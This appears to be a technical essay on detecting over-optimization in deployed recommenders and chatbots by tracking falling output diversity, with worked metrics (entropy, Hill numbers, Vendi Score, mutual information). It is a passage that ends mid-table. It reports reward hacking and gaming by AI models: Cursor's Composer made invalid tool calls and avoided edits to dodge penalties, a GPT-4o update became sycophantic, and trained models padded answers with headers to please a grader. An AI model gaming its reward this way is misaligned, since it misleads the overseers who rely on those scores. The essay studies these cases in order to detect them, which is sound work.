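# Narrowing outputs as a warning sign of over-optimization in deployed systems

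## Live optimizers, proxies and over-optimization

Over-optimization means continuing to optimize a measurable proxy for a goal after further gains on the proxy start to make results on the goal itself worse. Machine learning systems are prone to it because they optimize whatever number their designers give them, and that number is almost never the goal itself. For example, a video app can count the minutes people watch but not whether they are glad a month later that they watched. Feed rankers, chatbots and other systems that keep optimizing after launch remain prone to it, and may drift toward a few kinds of output that score well, such as one headline formula or one style of bulleted answer, without serving anyone better.

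### The loop

A live optimizer repeats a cycle. A user provides an input by opening the app or typing a question. A policy, the rule that turns inputs into outputs, picks what to show or write. The output receives a score, and an update changes the policy to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The changed policy then handles the next input.

Facebook Reels, a feed of short videos, is a typical ranker. According to Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, the system first collects candidate videos, and a lightweight model cuts them to between 10 and 100. Other models then predict how long the user will watch each video and whether she will like it, hide it or ask to see less of its kind. The system computes a relevance score from these predictions and sorts the videos by it. The user's subsequent behavior feeds into the next round of predictions, and the models change frequently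 as the system learns.

Chatbots have usually been optimized more slowly, through successive releases. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process for GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had received five major updates in about a year. For each update, the company used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to prompts, reward signals rate them, and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely. A small share of users then tried the candidate model, and OpenAI compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between paired answers and their usage. The company is part of the optimizer because it releases candidates that do well on these measures and holds back those that do badly, so the measures shape the model between training runs as well as during them.

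*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, turns users' reactions to its coding model Composer into reward signals and deploys a retrained version as often as every five hours. Each new version goes through a set of automatic evaluations before it reaches users.

### Proxy and true objective

The proxy is the score in the loop, such as clicks, watch time, thumbs-up ratings or the output of a reward model, which predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. The true objective is what the proxy stands in for, such as lasting benefit to the user. Operators observe the true objective rarely, late or at extra expense.

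The gap between a proxy and its target is sometimes measurable. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that the company asked randomly chosen viewers to what extent the video they had just seen matched their interests. Meta then checked its older rules for inferring interest against the answers. The rules had a precision of 48.3%, so when they marked a video as a true interest, the viewer agreed less than half the time. A model that learned from the survey answers reached 63.2%. This better model is still a proxy, since a viewer who answers within seconds can report interest but can hardly report whether the video was beneficial.

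In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that ratings and pairwise comparisons of chatbot responses capture immediate feelings of relief, convenience and validation, but hardly capture effects on a person's skills or friendships, which build up over repeated use. They base this on a synthesis of existing studies and do not attribute the harms they list solely to these training signals.

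Proxy exploitation means producing outputs that score well because of an error in the proxy. Cursor's Composer model, for example, often has to call tools to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls, so the model avoided a penalty when it made an invalid call on a task it was likely to fail. Training therefore came to favor invalid calls on hard tasks, which Cursor fixed by counting them as failures. Because over-optimization describes a system's whole course rather than particular outputs, a policy can exploit its proxy in some cases while its users still benefit on balance.

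Over-optimization is also easy to confuse with overfitting. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that an overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimized model really does improve on the proxy, but the proxy never fully matched the real goal. Fresh data scored with the same proxy will therefore still show an improvement and won't reveal the problem.

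Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That is a little too strong for a live system, because the measure often works well for a while after it becomes a target, and it is hard to know when it has stopped.

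### True quality under a rising proxy

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, recorded the whole course of over-optimization in a set of training runs. Because the models were still in training, the runs show the mechanism but not how often it occurs in deployed systems. In the main run, they trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, on medical prompts. Each prompt came with a rubric of about thirty criteria on average, some specific to the question and others generic, such as "well-organized". GPT-4o-mini, a cheap language model, checked every answer against the rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria satisfied. Every 20 steps, the team also tested the model on 1,000 separate medical prompts with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4o-mini graded these answers, as did Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another developer whose grades were not used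 in training.

At first the two scores rose together. The independent score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy grader's score kept climbing, to 72%. By step 600 the model was worse than it had been at step 240. In a parallel run on science questions, the independent score fell about 22 points from its peak.

The size of the gap between the graders' scores proves little, because one grader may simply be stricter, but constant strictness cannot make one curve fall while the other rises. A stronger grader whose own mistakes changed as the answers changed could produce the pattern, and Yang and colleagues concede that the curves alone cannot rule this out. The answers are evidence against it, though, since late in training they consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every answer to the science questions reached the length limit. The disagreement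 was also lopsided. At step 600 of the medical run, the weaker grader gave credit that the stronger one did not on 41.5% of criteria, and the reverse happened on 2.5%. Nearly every configuration was run only once, so the exact step of the peak is weak evidence.

Researchers have had numbers for this curve since Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurement. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so a large "gold" reward model played the part of the people, and smaller reward models learned from its verdicts and served as proxies. The team then optimized language models against the proxies in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They expressed the amount of optimization as a distance d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler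 (KL) divergence between the optimized policy and the original one. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For best-of-n sampling the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α is the initial gain per unit of distance and β governs how fast the proxy's errors eat into it. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the entire gain has gone. Reinforcement learning gave a curve with log d in place of the d inside the bracket, and it also rises and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 draws and then tested it on up to 60,000, where it held.

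Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy were the true score plus well-behaved random error, harder selection would partly select for the error, but true quality would still rise slowly. The fall in true quality therefore requires a worse kind of error, such as the proxy being systematically wrong on kinds of output that only a strong optimizer reaches.

The location of the peak depends on how much preference data the proxy was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the KL divergence and the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons behind the reward model. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles that logarithm, so it roughly doubles the divergence the data can support. More feedback therefore postpones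 the peak slowly. An operator cannot locate the peak with either formula without fitting it to measurements of true quality, which a live service lacks.

### Why operators look at outputs

The most common obstacle is that outcomes arrive late. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) notes that retention and lifetime revenue take weeks or months to observe, so product teams decide on early signals such as click-through rate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) points out that coding agents' delayed outcomes are also available only for changes that reviewers accept. Another obstacle is cost. In the medical runs, the stronger grader was about twenty times as expensive as the cheap one, which made it affordable for periodic checks but not for every answer.

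Proxies can still be useful. Amudala cites a study of 200 A/B tests at Netflix in which predictions from 14 days of data agreed with 63-day outcomes 95% of the time. In his own 80 simulated tests, decisions based on early engagement matched decisions based on the long-term outcome 98.4% of the time. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because the long-term outcome favored launch in 79 of the tests, so always launching would have scored about the same. Even the Netflix result concerns one change at a time. A proxy can be right about nearly every small change and still mislead over several hundred if the changes keep moving the system toward the region where the proxy is wrong.

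OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to ChatGPT because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before release, offline evaluations generally looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the model, but no evaluation tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers who had read the model's outputs warned that its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update, completed the rollout on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

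Outputs are also available immediately, so a service can count the kinds it sends without running a survey or waiting. Such a count helped in a second episode at Cursor. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and code it did not write could not earn a penalty. Training therefore pushed the model to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Jackson and colleagues write that the editing rate would have dropped steeply without intervention, but they caught the shift through monitoring and changed the reward. Editing was an obvious thing to count, but many exploits will favor patterns that nobody thought to monitor.

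A measure of overall diversity might catch those too. An optimizer moves probability toward the outputs that score highest, so if an error in the proxy gives a handful of patterns the top scores, the system should produce those patterns more often. This narrowing, a sustained fall in the diversity of a system's outputs, could show up in the logs before retention, complaints or expert audits reveal any harm. The *Rubric Dropout* runs only partly fit this account. On science questions, the entropy of the exploiting policy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over possible next words, averaged 0.295 between steps 300 and 600, compared with 0.347 for a policy whose training randomly omitted some criteria at each step, which made the rubric harder to exploit and preserved more quality. But Yang and colleagues took those averages after the independent score had peaked, so they show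 that narrowing accompanied the decline, but not whether it came first.

Outputs also narrow when a system gets better. A ranker that learns that a user cares about chess stops offering her car reviews. A chatbot that used to give four different answers to a sum, three of them wrong, ends up giving the right one every time. Diversity falls in both cases because quality has risen, and a count of output patterns cannot by itself distinguish these improvements from over-optimization, such as a model learning to add headers because its grader rewards them.

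## Measuring how varied a system's outputs are

An operator has to measure a fall in diversity before judging whether it is good or bad, and the common measures can give conflicting results for the same logs. Suppose a news site's system writes headlines and learns from clicks. It uses four patterns: teasers ("You won't believe what this doctor found"), questions, numbered lists and plain summaries. In March, 40% of its headlines are teasers, 30% questions, 20% lists and 10% summaries. By June, 85% are teasers and each of the other patterns makes up 5%.

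The measures disagree because diversity has several components. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, adopt a division from earlier work outside computer science. Variety is the number of kinds present, balance is how evenly the items are spread over those kinds, and disparity is how different the kinds are from one another. In June the headline system still has four kinds but has lost balance, so a measure that responds only to variety would show no change.

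### Entropy and the effective number

Shannon entropy responds to both variety and balance. If p_i is the share of outputs that follow pattern i, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

The entropy H is the average surprise of learning which pattern the next output follows, where rarer patterns are more surprising. It is zero when every output follows the same pattern. With four patterns, it is highest, at 2 bits, when all four are equally common. Entropy was 1.85 bits in March (0.529 + 0.521 + 0.464 + 0.332) and 0.85 bits in June.

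Most people find a loss of one bit hard to interpret, so it helps to convert the entropy H into an effective number, 2^H. This gives 3.6 for March and 1.8 for June, so June's headlines are about as diverse as 1.8 equally common patterns. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, favor effective numbers because their ratios are meaningful. Doubling the number of equally common patterns doubles the effective number, so it is fair to say the headline system has lost half its diversity.

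However, different distributions can have the same effective number. A system with only two patterns, at 73% and 27%, would also have an effective number of 1.8. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, discuss the same ambiguity in a study of metaphors written by language models, and they read the effective number together with the share of the most common pattern. Entropy also takes no account of which pattern is most common. If teasers and summaries had swapped shares in March, the entropy would have been the same, as would every other measure based on shares alone. An operator should keep each pattern's share as well as the summary figure.

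### Concentration and coverage

The sum of squared shares, Σ p_i², is the probability that two headlines picked at random follow the same pattern. It rises from 0.30 in March to 0.73 in June. Its inverse, another effective number, falls from 3.3 to 1.4.

The inverse sum of squares gives rare patterns almost no weight, because it squares each pattern's share. If the system had used fifteen minor patterns at 1% each in June instead of three at 5%, the entropy-based effective number would have been 2.3 instead of 1.8, but the inverse sum of squares would have stayed at 1.4. The inverse sum of squares is therefore good for detecting one pattern taking over but poor for detecting the loss of niche material.

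Both effective numbers belong to a family that ecologists call Hill numbers:

N_q = (Σ p_i^q)^(1/(1−q))

Order q = 0 counts the patterns present, the limit as q approaches 1 gives the entropy version, and order 2 gives the inverse of the sum of squared proportions. Higher orders give more weight to common patterns.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, measures only balance. With n available patterns it is

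G = Σ_i Σ_j |p_i − p_j| / 2n

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all the shares are equal and approaches 1 when one pattern out of many accounts for every output. For the headlines, it rises from 0.25 to 0.60. It doesn't measure how many patterns a system uses, so it is 0 for a system with two equally common patterns and for one with forty. It also depends on whether the list of available patterns includes unused ones. If the headline system had four more patterns that it never used, the coefficient would rise from 0.625 to 0.80, half the original increase.

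Coverage is the share of available patterns that appear in a period. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, compute it for a shop by dividing the number of different items recommended across all users by the size of the catalog. Coverage counts an item shown to one person the same as an item shown to everyone, so they also report the Gini coefficient. In the headline example, coverage stays at 100% because every pattern still appears occasionally.

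Coverage is more useful than entropy for detecting the loss of rare outputs. For example, a music service might have 100,000 songs, with the less popular half receiving 0.1% of recommendations. If the service stopped recommending that half, coverage would fall by 50 percentage points, but entropy would fall by less than 0.03 bits.

| Measure | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy (bits) | 1.85 | 0.85 |
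| Effective number, from entropy | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Sum of squared shares | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Inverse sum of squares | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Coverage | 100% | 100% |

### Counting distinct outputs

Chatbot answers have no list of patterns to check against, as a shop has a catalog. One way to measure their variety is to divide the number of different n-grams (sequences of n words) by the total number. This takes little computation and needs no model, but it reflects only wording. "You won't believe what this doctor found" and "Nobody expected what her dentist discovered" contain eleven word pairs, none of them repeated, so they get the top score of 1 even though they are the same teaser. The ratio also tends to fall as texts get longer, because common phrases recur, which can make longer answers look less varied.

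The alternative is to group outputs by meaning and count the groups. Software can do this with a language inference model, which predicts whether one statement implies another. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) describes this approach as a way to measure the variety of propositions or opinions. More often, software converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, and looks for clusters.

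The number of clusters found in a set of outputs depends heavily on the clustering method. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 language models each write 50 metaphors about time. They reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues obtained 2,150 answers to the same prompt, written by 43 models, from the original team and ran three clustering methods on them. One method selected 42 or 44 clusters, depending on how many of the embedding's dimensions it used. Another found five, and the third suggested four.

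There may be no correct number of clusters. A cluster count can still show change over time if the operator fixes the method and its settings in advance and sorts the outputs of both periods into the same set of clusters. Like coverage, the count doesn't measure how evenly the outputs are distributed, so it is better to compute each cluster's share of the outputs and then the entropy of those shares.

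### Similarity and the Vendi Score

Another approach is to compare outputs in pairs instead of grouping them. The most common measure of this type is the average similarity over all pairs, usually calculated as the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. Suppose for simplicity that two headlines have similarity 1 if they follow the same pattern and 0 otherwise. The average dissimilarity is then one minus the sum of the patterns' squared shares, which falls from 0.70 to 0.27. Friedman and Dieng point out that this average becomes less sensitive as diversity grows. Going from two equally common patterns to four raises it from 0.5 to 0.75, but going from 20 to 40 raises it only from 0.95 to 0.975.

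Their Vendi Score is an effective number that takes similarity into account. The operator takes n outputs and chooses a similarity function that gives 1 for any output compared with itself. The function must also be positive semidefinite, a technical condition that rules out negative eigenvalues in the next step. The similarities of all pairs fill an n-by-n table K. Dividing K by n and computing its eigenvalues λ_i yields numbers that are never negative and add up to 1, so they can play the part of shares:

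VS = exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i)

The score is n if the outputs have nothing in common and 1 if they are all the same. With the all-or-nothing similarity above, the nonzero eigenvalues are the shares of the four patterns, so the score matches the entropy-based effective number, 3.6 in March and 1.8 in June. But teasers and questions are fairly similar, since neither gives the answer. If their similarity is 0.8, the score is 2.8 in March and 1.6 in June, because using both adds little to the score.

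Computation time grows with the cube of n, but with embeddings of length d it can grow as d²n instead, which is manageable for large logs. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the construction to the other Hill numbers. The order-2 version, one divided by the sum of squared eigenvalues, takes less computation because it can be calculated directly from the squared similarities. *Conditional Vendi Score* (Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues, 2026) uses both versions to separate the variety a model adds from the variety that comes from the prompts.

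Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures on collections of 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia. They separately varied the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread across topics, and the number of broader domains the topics came from, then checked whether each measure ranked the collections correctly. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the best measure, graph entropy, averaged 0.88 and the Vendi Score averaged 0.77. Average pairwise distance did much worse, and the researchers advise against using it. No measure responded to only one of the three properties, so a fall in any of these scores doesn't show whether the system has dropped some patterns, come to favor a few, or kept patterns that resemble each other more.

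These results depend on the embedding. When Su and colleagues switched to an embedding that captures writing style, the measures could no longer rank the collections by topic. Average pairwise distance did reasonably well on variety and balance with one of the other embeddings of meaning, so its poor results are partly due to the choice of embedding.

Text length can distort similarity measures even more. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) re-examined a finding from Liu's earlier work. Using six million Reddit comments, he had found that conservatives' comments became more alike after late 2022, relative to their previous trend, while liberals' changed far less. He had measured this by average cosine similarity under DeBERTa, a language model whose embeddings were not meant for comparing sentences.

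Liu and Shu took 20,000 comments and cut each one to its first 10 words, then to its first 20, and so on up to 150. Average similarity rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150, an increase eight times the size of the reported effect. They then replaced every comment in the data with a random one of about the same length, from any group and any month, and this still reproduced 81% of the difference between conservatives and liberals. Conservatives' comments had been getting shorter until 2022 and then stopped, which appeared in the measure as a break in the similarity trend.

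Even embeddings designed for comparing sentences can be sensitive to text length. In the same truncation test, similarity under one of them rose from 0.452 to 0.612, while under another it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151. Computing similarity separately within five bands of text length and averaging the results worked with every embedding. A chatbot operator has good reason to do the same, since a new release may well write longer answers than the old one.

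A fixed similarity threshold needs a baseline from answers to the same prompt. Jiang and colleagues treated answers with a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence and compared them with answers to unrelated prompts, whose typical similarity is about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used a baseline of answers that addressed the same prompt but expressed different ideas. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remained after this correction. But without such a baseline, an alarm set at 0.8 would partly measure whether answers stay on topic.

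### What counts as one pattern

All of these formulas require a rule for when two outputs count as the same, and the result for the headline system depends on that rule. If only identical wording counts as a repeat, probably every headline is unique and diversity is at its maximum in both months. If headlines count as the same when they share a subject, diversity follows the news and may not change at all. If they count as the same when they share a template, the effective number falls by half, from 3.6 to 1.8. If they are grouped by tactic, with teasers and questions merged because both withhold the answer, it falls by about a third, from 2.2 to 1.5.

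Real systems show the same dependence. Hu, Underwood and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 language models on 25 metrics covering five dimensions of language. The models' answers were similar in overall meaning but differed in vocabulary, structure and conventions of interaction. Between 2024 and 2026, answers from the same model became more alike, but 14 of the 21 between-model metrics that changed significantly showed different models moving apart. These changes over time are less certain than the comparison of the 18 models, because the newer models also differ from the older ones in size and architecture.

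Hu and colleagues also had eight people rate 90 pairs of texts for similarity in meaning and in form. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.417 with the ratings for meaning and only 0.140 with those for form. A metric that matched the texts sentence by sentence had a correlation of 0.606 with the ratings for meaning. The sample is small, but the weak correlation with form matters for monitoring because the repeated headers and placeholder lists in the *Rubric Dropout* runs were largely similarities in form. An operator watching only embedding similarity could have missed them.

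By contrast, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Dehghani, 2025), a study of more than 880,000 texts, reports that when language models polish people's writing, the core content survives but the style becomes more uniform. The variance in writing complexity fell by 21% to 50%. The two findings are compatible because a person's draft supplies the content of a rewritten text, whereas a model answering an open question has to supply the content itself. A monitor built for one product may therefore measure the wrong thing in another.

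A system can vary its wording while using a narrower range of tactics. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compares essay feedback from six models with feedback from people. Corrections appeared in 56% of model comments and 25% of human comments, and commands in 73% of model comments and 47% of human comments. Models rarely asked students to evaluate their own writing or connect ideas across the essay. Measured by embedding similarity, the models' comments were 27% to 50% more alike than the human ones. The gap widened to between 48% and 59% after the researchers masked superficial variation, so a larger share of the variety was superficial in the models' comments than in the human ones.

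Measured variety also depends on how finely the outputs are categorized. In the study by Yang, Sun and colleagues, language models acted as shoppers in a simulated toy store, and the recommender retrained on their choices over 15 rounds. For one recommender, OneRec, the average entropy of a user's recommendations stayed at about one and a half times its starting value when the researchers used the third level of the store's category tree. It ended below its starting value when they used the broader second level. On average, OneRec was offering shoppers a wider range of fine categories within a narrower range of broad ones.

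A small change in what gets counted can have a large effect on the result. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each of 750 new metaphors compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. When they counted every comparison, the effective number was 6.23. But 132 of the answers offered several metaphors to choose from, and without those answers the effective number was 1.86. A change in how often a chatbot offers options could therefore change this measure a lot, even if its favorite metaphor stayed the same.

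Another way to measure diversity is to count factual claims. Augenstein (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, extracted 70 million claims from the answers of 27 models on 155 topics. The claims had become substantially more diverse over three years, although every system remained less diverse than a web search. Measuring only the similarity of answers could easily have shown a decline in diversity over much of the same period.

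Sometimes the choice of measure makes little difference. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) tested 23 models in 13 languages and found that outputs from the same model were similar to one another, both under three embeddings and under a measure of wording alone. Agreement across measures is much stronger evidence of narrowing than a fall in one measure.

An operator should measure variety in several ways, including variety in the features that the proxy is likely to reward by mistake. These might be headline templates and emotional tactics for a system that learns from clicks, or answer length, headers and stock phrases for a chatbot with an automatic grader. A general similarity measure can help detect narrowing that the specific measures miss, but only in features that its embedding captures.

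### Estimating diversity from logs

Logs are a sample of what a system would produce, and small samples make it look less diverse than it is because rare patterns are often absent by chance. For example, a sample of 20 headlines from June has a 36% chance of containing no lists. The chance is the same for questions and for summaries. Average coverage in such samples is 73%, although the true figure is 100%.

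Entropy computed from observed shares is also too low on average. Random variation makes the observed shares more uneven than the true ones, and this lowers entropy more often than it raises it. The standard Miller–Madow correction adds

(m − 1) / 2n

to the observed entropy, where m is the number of patterns seen and n is the number of outputs. This is in natural units, so for bits one divides by 0.693. With 30 March headlines that include all four patterns, the correction is 0.05 natural units, or 0.07 bits. With a thousand headlines it is negligible. The correction is too small when many rare patterns are missing from the sample, because m is then too low as well.

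Even large logs have this problem when there are many patterns. Suppose a recommender spreads its output evenly over 2,000 categories, and an analyst samples 40,000 recommendations one week and 10,000 the next. The bias is about 0.025 natural units in the first week and 0.1 in the second, so the effective number appears to fall by about 7% even though only the sample size changed.

Ecologists, who face the same problem when they compare species counts from large and small catches, use rarefaction. The analyst draws random subsamples from the larger log, each the size of the smaller one, computes the measure on each and averages the results. For the number of patterns there is an exact formula, so no drawing is necessary. If a log has N outputs, of which N_i follow pattern i, the expected number of patterns in a subsample of size s is

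Σ_i [1 − C(N − N_i, s) / C(N, s)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the probability that the subsample contains no example of pattern i.

Rarefaction makes two periods comparable but does not recover the true diversity of either. It also changes what coverage measures, since rarefied coverage can fall because of worse balance alone. With 20 headlines from each month, expected coverage is 97% in March and 73% in June, even though the system never stopped using any pattern. Repeating the comparison at several sample sizes helps because one period may show more patterns than the other in small samples but fewer in large ones.

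Similarity measures also need samples of equal size. Jalali and colleagues prove that the number of outputs needed to estimate their conditional Vendi Score reliably can grow with the number of embedding dimensions. They reduce the number needed by keeping only the largest eigenvalues. Their order-2 version avoids the problem, and its error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size.

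An estimate also needs a margin of error. The usual method is the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the data with replacement, recomputes the measure each time and takes the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. It should sample users, keeping each user's outputs together, because outputs for the same person tend to be similar. If each user sees 50 headlines, and the correlation between whether one is a teaser and whether another is equals 0.1, the variance of the overall teaser share is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9 times what it would be for independent headlines. Resampling individual headlines would then make the interval about 2.4 times too narrow and cause many false alarms.

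Resampling users with replacement leaves some out and repeats others, which slightly lowers measured diversity. This bias largely cancels in the difference between two periods, so the analyst should compute the confidence interval for that difference directly. If the same users appear in both periods, each draw of a user should include that user's outputs from both.

Heavy users can also dominate the average, even when the statistics are correct. In one check, Liu and Shu averaged the embeddings of each author's comments in a month into one, so that a few prolific people could not drive the result. An operator can do something similar by giving every user equal weight. This describes what a typical user receives rather than what the system mostly produces, which the unweighted figure captures. The two measures can move differently if heavy users' feeds narrow first.

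Tests for a break in trend can give too many false positives on long series of monthly figures, because neighboring months tend to move together. In simulations where nothing changed, Liu and Shu's test still found a break in 10% to 15% of runs at the 5% significance level, despite a standard adjustment for correlation between months.

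## Variety within one input and variety across inputs

Any diversity figure for a system's pooled outputs combines the variety among outputs for the same input with the variety among outputs for different inputs. If one shrinks while the other grows, the pooled figure may not change.

Suppose a service has two equally common types of input and two output patterns, A and B. System S always answers type 1 with A and type 2 with B. System T picks A or B at random for both types. Both systems produce half A and half B, so both have a pooled entropy of 1 bit and an effective number of 2. A dashboard of pooled outputs would look the same for both, although only S's output depends on the input.

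### The entropy identity

Let X be the type of an input and Y the pattern of the output. The pooled entropy then splits exactly into two parts:

H(Y) = I(X;Y) + H(Y|X)

H(Y) is the marginal diversity, the entropy of all outputs together. H(Y|X) is the within-input diversity. To get it, the analyst computes the entropy of the outputs for each input type separately and averages the results, weighting each type by its share of traffic. I(X;Y) is the mutual information, which measures input dependence:

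I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(y|x) / p(y)]

Input dependence compares how common a pattern is for one type of input with how common it is overall. It equals the average number of bits of information that an output provides about its input. System S has an input dependence of 1 bit and a within-input diversity of 0 bits, while System T has an input dependence of 0 bits and a within-input diversity of 1 bit.

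All three terms depend on the share of each input type, so a change in traffic can change them even if the system stays the same. In a recommender, X can be the individual user. H(Y|X) then describes the variety within one person's feed, and H(Y) describes the variety across everyone's feeds combined.

The split depends on how the operator defines the input types. If A is chess videos, B is car reviews and the operator records only users' age groups, system T might still be giving every chess fan chess videos and every car fan car reviews. Its input dependence would be zero when measured by age group and 1 bit when measured by interest. Dividing the types more finely never lowers the true input dependence, but it leaves fewer outputs per type. At the extreme, every input is unique and has one output, so the observed within-input diversity is zero and all variety seems to come from the inputs.

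Small samples exaggerate input dependence for the same reason. With k input types, m patterns and n outputs, the estimate is too high by about (k − 1)(m − 1)/(2n) nats when there is no real dependence. For 100 types, 20 patterns and 10,000 outputs, that is 0.14 bits. With half as many outputs it is 0.27 bits, so a drop in output volume would look like better tailoring. An analyst can estimate this bias by repeatedly shuffling the input labels, recomputing the measure each time and averaging the results.

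Within-input diversity can also be deliberate. Zhang, Xin and Zhong (2026), in *Where You Inject Diversity Matters*, divide it further into variation from something the designer varies on purpose, such as a different outline for each answer, and leftover randomness from sampling. Removing the outlines would lower within-input diversity without any optimization.

### Template collapse

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, applied the identity to language models in training. They used reinforcement learning to teach mostly small models to solve tasks such as Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The models wrote a passage of reasoning before each action, and these passages play the part of Y. Crossing the two kinds of variety gives four regimes:

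| | High input dependence | Low input dependence |
|---|---|---|
| High within-input diversity | Diverse reasoning | Template collapse |
| Low within-input diversity | Compressed reasoning | Low-entropy collapse |

Diverse reasoning is the regime Wang and colleagues want. In template collapse, the passages for one puzzle differ from one another, but any of them would suit another puzzle about as well. System T is an extreme case of template collapse, while system S falls under compressed reasoning because its outputs fit their inputs but never vary for a given input. An entropy monitor would flag S but not T.

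*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes what is probably a low-entropy collapse. A model being trained to write code edits almost never earned a reward. Within 30 training steps, its entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 and its outputs shrank to about four tokens (word fragments). The model had hardly any reward to exploit, so the collapse came from a lack of useful feedback.

Passages of reasoning almost never repeat word for word, so it is impossible to estimate their mutual information by counting. Wang and colleagues use the model's own probabilities instead:

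1. They take P prompts and several passages for each.
2. For every passage, they compute its probability under each of the P prompts, including the one that produced it.
3. They divide its probability under its own prompt by its average probability across all P prompts, and take the logarithm.
4. They average these logarithms over all passages.

In system S, output A has probability 1 under its own input and 0 under the other, so the average is 0.5 and the logarithm of the ratio of 1 to 0.5 is 1 bit. In system T, both probabilities are 0.5, so the result is 0 bits. The method therefore gives the right answer for both systems.

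The same probabilities also give retrieval accuracy, which is easier to interpret. For each passage, the analyst guesses that it came from the prompt under which it is most probable, then counts how often the guess is right. If the passages were unrelated to their prompts, the guess would be right one time in P with P prompts, or 1.56% of the time with 64. Most of the experiments used training batches of only 8 prompts, for which the chance rate is 12.5%.

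An operator who adopts these measures should keep the number of prompts per batch fixed, because it limits how high the estimate can go. The average in step 3 includes the passage's own prompt, so the ratio can't exceed the number of prompts, P, and the estimate for a whole passage can't exceed 3 bits with 8 prompts or 6 bits with 64. The main version of the estimate divides by the number of tokens, so longer answers can lower it even if they fit their prompts just as well. Longer answers probably raise retrieval accuracy, because they contain more clues to their source.

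When Wang and colleagues trained without their proposed remedy, retrieval accuracy fell well before task success did, while within-input entropy stayed high. Across their runs with different training settings, the best measure of input dependence had a Spearman rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, where 1 means perfect agreement. The entropy measures had correlations of −0.11 to −0.14, so higher entropy went with slightly worse results.

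A correlation of 0.39 is modest, and it is the highest among several versions of the measure. Some individual experiments also show the opposite pattern. In one comparison on Sokoban, training on only the best and worst attempts at each puzzle raised success from 12.9% to 16.8% but lowered measured input dependence from 0.83 to 0.20. In another, the most successful rule for choosing training puzzles raised success from 17% to 45% but lowered retrieval accuracy from 54% to 36%. Choosing puzzles by the length of the model's output raised retrieval accuracy to 91% but lowered success to 16%. Input dependence is therefore evidence about quality, but operators cannot rely on it instead of measuring quality.

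### Specialization against a single trick

These results suggest using input dependence to interpret narrowing. Input dependence should rise when a system specializes by giving each type of input the few outputs that suit it, and fall when the system gives everyone the same kind of output because its proxy scores that kind too highly.

Suppose half of the news site's stories are about health and half about politics. In March, health headlines are 60% teasers and 40% questions, while politics headlines are 40% numbered lists and 20% each teasers, questions and plain summaries. Together these give the March shares stated earlier. In June, 85% of headlines were teasers. Suppose that share was the same for both subjects. In an alternative June, the system specializes, so every health story gets a teaser and every politics story gets a plain summary.

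| Bits | March | June, teasers everywhere | June, specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
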